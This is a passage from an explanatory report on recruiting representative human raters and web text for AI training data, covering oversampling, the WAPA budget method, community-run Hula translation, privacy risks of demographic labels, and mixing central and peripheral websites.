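A proportional sample may still include too few members of a small group for researchers to learn what that group wants. Researchers can oversample the group by recruiting more members than its share of the population, then giving each one less weight in estimates for the whole population. For instance, *In your own words* aimed for a sample that was 10% Native American or Alaska Native and only 15% White.

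In the earlier example with five minority raters among 100, the standard error of the minority's estimate was about 13 percentage points. With 50 minority raters, it would be about 4, but the effective sample size for the population as a whole would be only about 74.

A developer can also oversample the groups whose views an AI model predicts worst. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) combined many AI ratings with a small number of human ones, and collected more of the human ratings from groups with large predicted errors. In a test on politeness with GPT-5.2, people aged 50 and over supplied an average of 12.2 ratings, compared with 9.2 under uniform sampling. The error in their group's estimate fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, but the average error across three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. For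 offensiveness, the older group's error fell by only 0.4 points and the average error rose from 3.9 to 6.0. In both tests, the other groups' estimates became less accurate on average.

Recruiting more raters from a group doesn't guarantee that a model's judgements will match theirs more closely. In a comparison of AI and human content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that the models' judgements were systematically distant from those of sub-Saharan African raters, even though these raters were the largest group in the pool, with 169 people. The comparison can't show whether the gap would have been wider with fewer of them.

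### Spending a fixed budget on a chosen goal

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat recruitment as a budgeting problem. A developer has AI models predict everyone's choices, but has the budget to replace only some of those predictions with people's real answers. The paper's method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), selects which people to ask and what to ask them about.

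Each person has a label score, which is 100% minus the average squared error in the labels that stand for their preferences. A real answer removes all the error for that question. WAPA repeatedly picks the question with the highest priority, where

priority ≈ expected reduction in error × person's weight × (person's label score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer sets the extra weight for members of a chosen target group and a parameter, ρ, that controls how much the method favours people whose preferences the labels currently represent badly. At ρ = 1 the method ignores how well each person is represented, and at lower values it favours those who are represented worse.

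At ρ = −5, a person with a score of 77% gets about 26% more priority than someone with 82%, if their questions would reduce error equally. A target group member with double weight gets priority over both at first. At ρ = 1 this advantage would never shrink, but at ρ = −5 it shrinks as the member's labels improve, and the member no longer has priority over the person at 82% after reaching about 98%.

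Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of synthetic people, with enough budget to label a fifth of all comparisons. A random tenth of the people served as the target group. These are the label scores for the collection representing Africa:

| How the budget is spent | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real answers | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
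| WAPA, best average | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, double weight for target group and ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Doubling the target group's weight while leaving ρ at 1 moved more than a third of the budget to that group, which made up a tenth of the people. More than two thirds of the group's comparisons then had real answers, compared with less than 15% of everyone else's. Lowering ρ to −5 returned some of the budget to the others, which raised the worst-served people's scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points across the four main collections.

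The goal made much less difference to the trained model. In two collections, Ding and colleagues trained models under four combinations of settings, and each measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. The choice of questions mattered more. WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that real answers to every question would have brought, while a method that chose the questions the first model was least certain about achieved 40% to 49%.

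WAPA can miss a group whose preferences all its AI models mispredict in the same way. It finds likely errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. If all four give a 90% chance that someone prefers answer A, the estimated error is 0.09. If that person in fact prefers B, the real error is 0.81, but the question will still have low priority. This failure is plausible because Occhipinti and colleagues found that models from five families had much the same racial default. The synthetic people in these experiments may also be easier for an AI to predict than real people.

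Stating the goal as two numbers makes it easier to dispute, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. A company could double the weight of its most profitable customers as easily as that of a neglected minority.

### Collection run by the community

A language community can do its own recruiting. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a project started and run by speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Its 77 translators and four reviewers have produced more than 12,000 English-Hula sentence pairs. The technology cost less than $20. Community members in cities, who often use Hula less but have more money, help fund prizes for translators in the villages, at a rate of 0.10 kina per sentence. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars.

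Vavanagi recruits its translators from a WhatsApp group about the Hula language, and the group's administrators review their work. This works well for reaching Hula speakers, whom a general platform would probably miss, but it could introduce a smaller version of the same skew within the community, because speakers outside the group are less likely to take part. The organisers added voice recording partly because some elders are uncomfortable writing Hula, although the platform still requires text. So far they have collected translations, and collecting preferences between AI answers might require a broader mix of people.

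The low cash cost doesn't reflect how much work is involved. *Amplify Initiative* (2025), a project to collect data with local experts, had to identify important local issues, find and train the experts, build a tool and decide on rewards. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) notes that giving communities control over their data takes time and trust, which limits how quickly such projects can grow. Communities may also want to set terms for companies that use the results. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) offers a licence for data in isiXhosa, a South African language, that permits broad research use and sets conditions for commercial use. *Terms of Care* (2026) examines how disability communities could turn their priorities into enforceable licence terms.

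The methods differ in what they cost and in what a developer must know about people:

| Method | What the developer needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Each recruit's characteristics and the population shares | Waiting for scarce recruits, or discarding common ones |
| Lottery panel | The same, plus a way to invite people at random | Unused ratings from people outside the panel |
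| Oversampling | Each recruit's group and its population share | Less precise results for everyone else |
| WAPA | A profile detailed enough to predict each person's choices | AI predictions for every comparison, as well as human answers |
| Community-run collection | Little about individuals, if the community does the recruiting | Organisers' time, trust and agreements about the data |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. At those prices, the 5,737 comparisons that DemPO's hard panel supplied would cost between about $570 and $4,000. But so few annotators couldn't meet quotas for seven characteristics, because 2% of 20 people is less than half a person, so a group of that size might not be represented at all. Much of the cost of a representative panel therefore comes from finding and training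 more people, even if each rating costs the same.

### Objections to group labels

DemPO requires data on raters, including their religion, ethnicity and marital status, that people may have good reasons not to share with an AI company. Sana and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and note that few public preference datasets record this much about their raters.

Not asking raters about their race or gender doesn't fully protect their privacy. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that answers to seemingly harmless survey questions could predict both substantially better than chance. Removing names may not be enough either. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) concluded that redaction had failed to keep participants anonymous in a set of interviews Anthropic released.

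A recruitment platform could reduce the risk by keeping the labels to itself and giving the developer only each rater's weight, which is all the soft panel needs for training. A rater with a rare combination of characteristics might still have a recognisable weight, so the platform would need to round the weights or cap the largest ones.

Another objection is that quotas treat a group as if its members all wanted the same thing. Sana and colleagues call quotas "imperfect proxies for values", and studies of raters have found wide disagreement within every group. Choosing members at random from each group partly answers this objection, because 20 randomly chosen group B students are more likely than a single spokesperson to include the group's dissenters, and will probably include some.

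The objection is stronger against methods that infer people's missing answers from those of similar people. In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao, Zollo and colleagues (2026) question a small number of people and use their answers and characteristics to infer what others would have said. This saves money, but it works badly for people whose views differ from those of others with similar recorded characteristics.

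Group labels may also be less useful than they look. In *Data Mixing for Group Preference Heterogeneity in Collaborative Filtering*, Liu, Kiyohara and Dean studied systems that recommend items based on many people's past choices. Adjusting how much training data came from each group didn't reliably bring recommendations closer to a target group's preferences. At the usual model size, the groups weren't different enough for the mix to matter, though adjusting it could help in very small models. Language models trained on ratings may behave differently, but the result is a reason to check whether a group's preferences differ before rebalancing the data.

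### Mixing central and peripheral websites

For web text, the closest equivalent to a quota is a fixed share for poorly connected sites. Badoni, Chen and Wang tested this in *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) with a method called WebGraphMix. They scored 13.9 million hosts in Common Crawl's link data by betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest routes between other hosts pass through a given host. They then took half of the training text from the most central hosts and half from the least central.

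A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on this equal mix averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for one trained on a uniform sample. Taking a quarter or three quarters of the text from central hosts gave 40.5% and 41.0%. A standard quality filter alone did better, at 42.3%, and combining it with the equal mix gave 43.8%. The benefit may depend on model size, since the best mix improved a model with 412 million parameters by only 0.1 points.

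The tests measured skills such as comprehension, factual knowledge and symbolic reasoning, not whether any community's views or way of writing had become better represented. Peripheral sites don't necessarily belong to minorities, and Badoni and colleagues' examples include a dance-film company and a personal creative-writing site. The researchers chose only among documents Common Crawl had already fetched, so the method can't recover sites the crawler missed. Still, the result suggests that a developer could include more text from the edges of the web without making the model less capable.

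### When peripheral pages contain AI text

Adding more peripheral pages can also bring earlier models' output into the training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier, compared with about 24% overall. Doubling that tier's share of pages from about two fifths to four fifths would raise the overall proportion with AI text only to about 26%. An equal mix of the most and least central tiers would lower it to about 20%, because the most central sites have so little AI text.

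The main problem is therefore in the pages added to represent a particular community, rather than in the overall mix. If a developer adds 1,000 peripheral pages and the community's sites are typical of their tier, about 275 of those pages could contain AI text. Some would be people's own articles with corrected grammar, but others might contain nothing that a member of the community wrote.

WebGraphMix's results may also be out of date. Its link data came from late 2023 and early 2024, when about 7% of .com pages contained AI text. By August 2026 that share had risen to 29.5%, so the same mix might help less on a new crawl.

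Removing AI text with a detector could create a new skew. One of the detectors considered for the Common Crawl study caught only 15% of AI text in a test on languages other than English. Detectors may also mistake human writing for AI text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have reached no conclusion. If a filter wrongly flagged one variety of English more often than others, it would remove writing that the developer was trying to add.

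Choosing sites by type would avoid some AI-generated text, which appears on 14.6% of .org pages and 6.1% of .edu pages. But it would favour communities with formal institutions. A community organisation could instead give the developer a list of sites whose authors it knows, which would also reach pages that few other sites link to.
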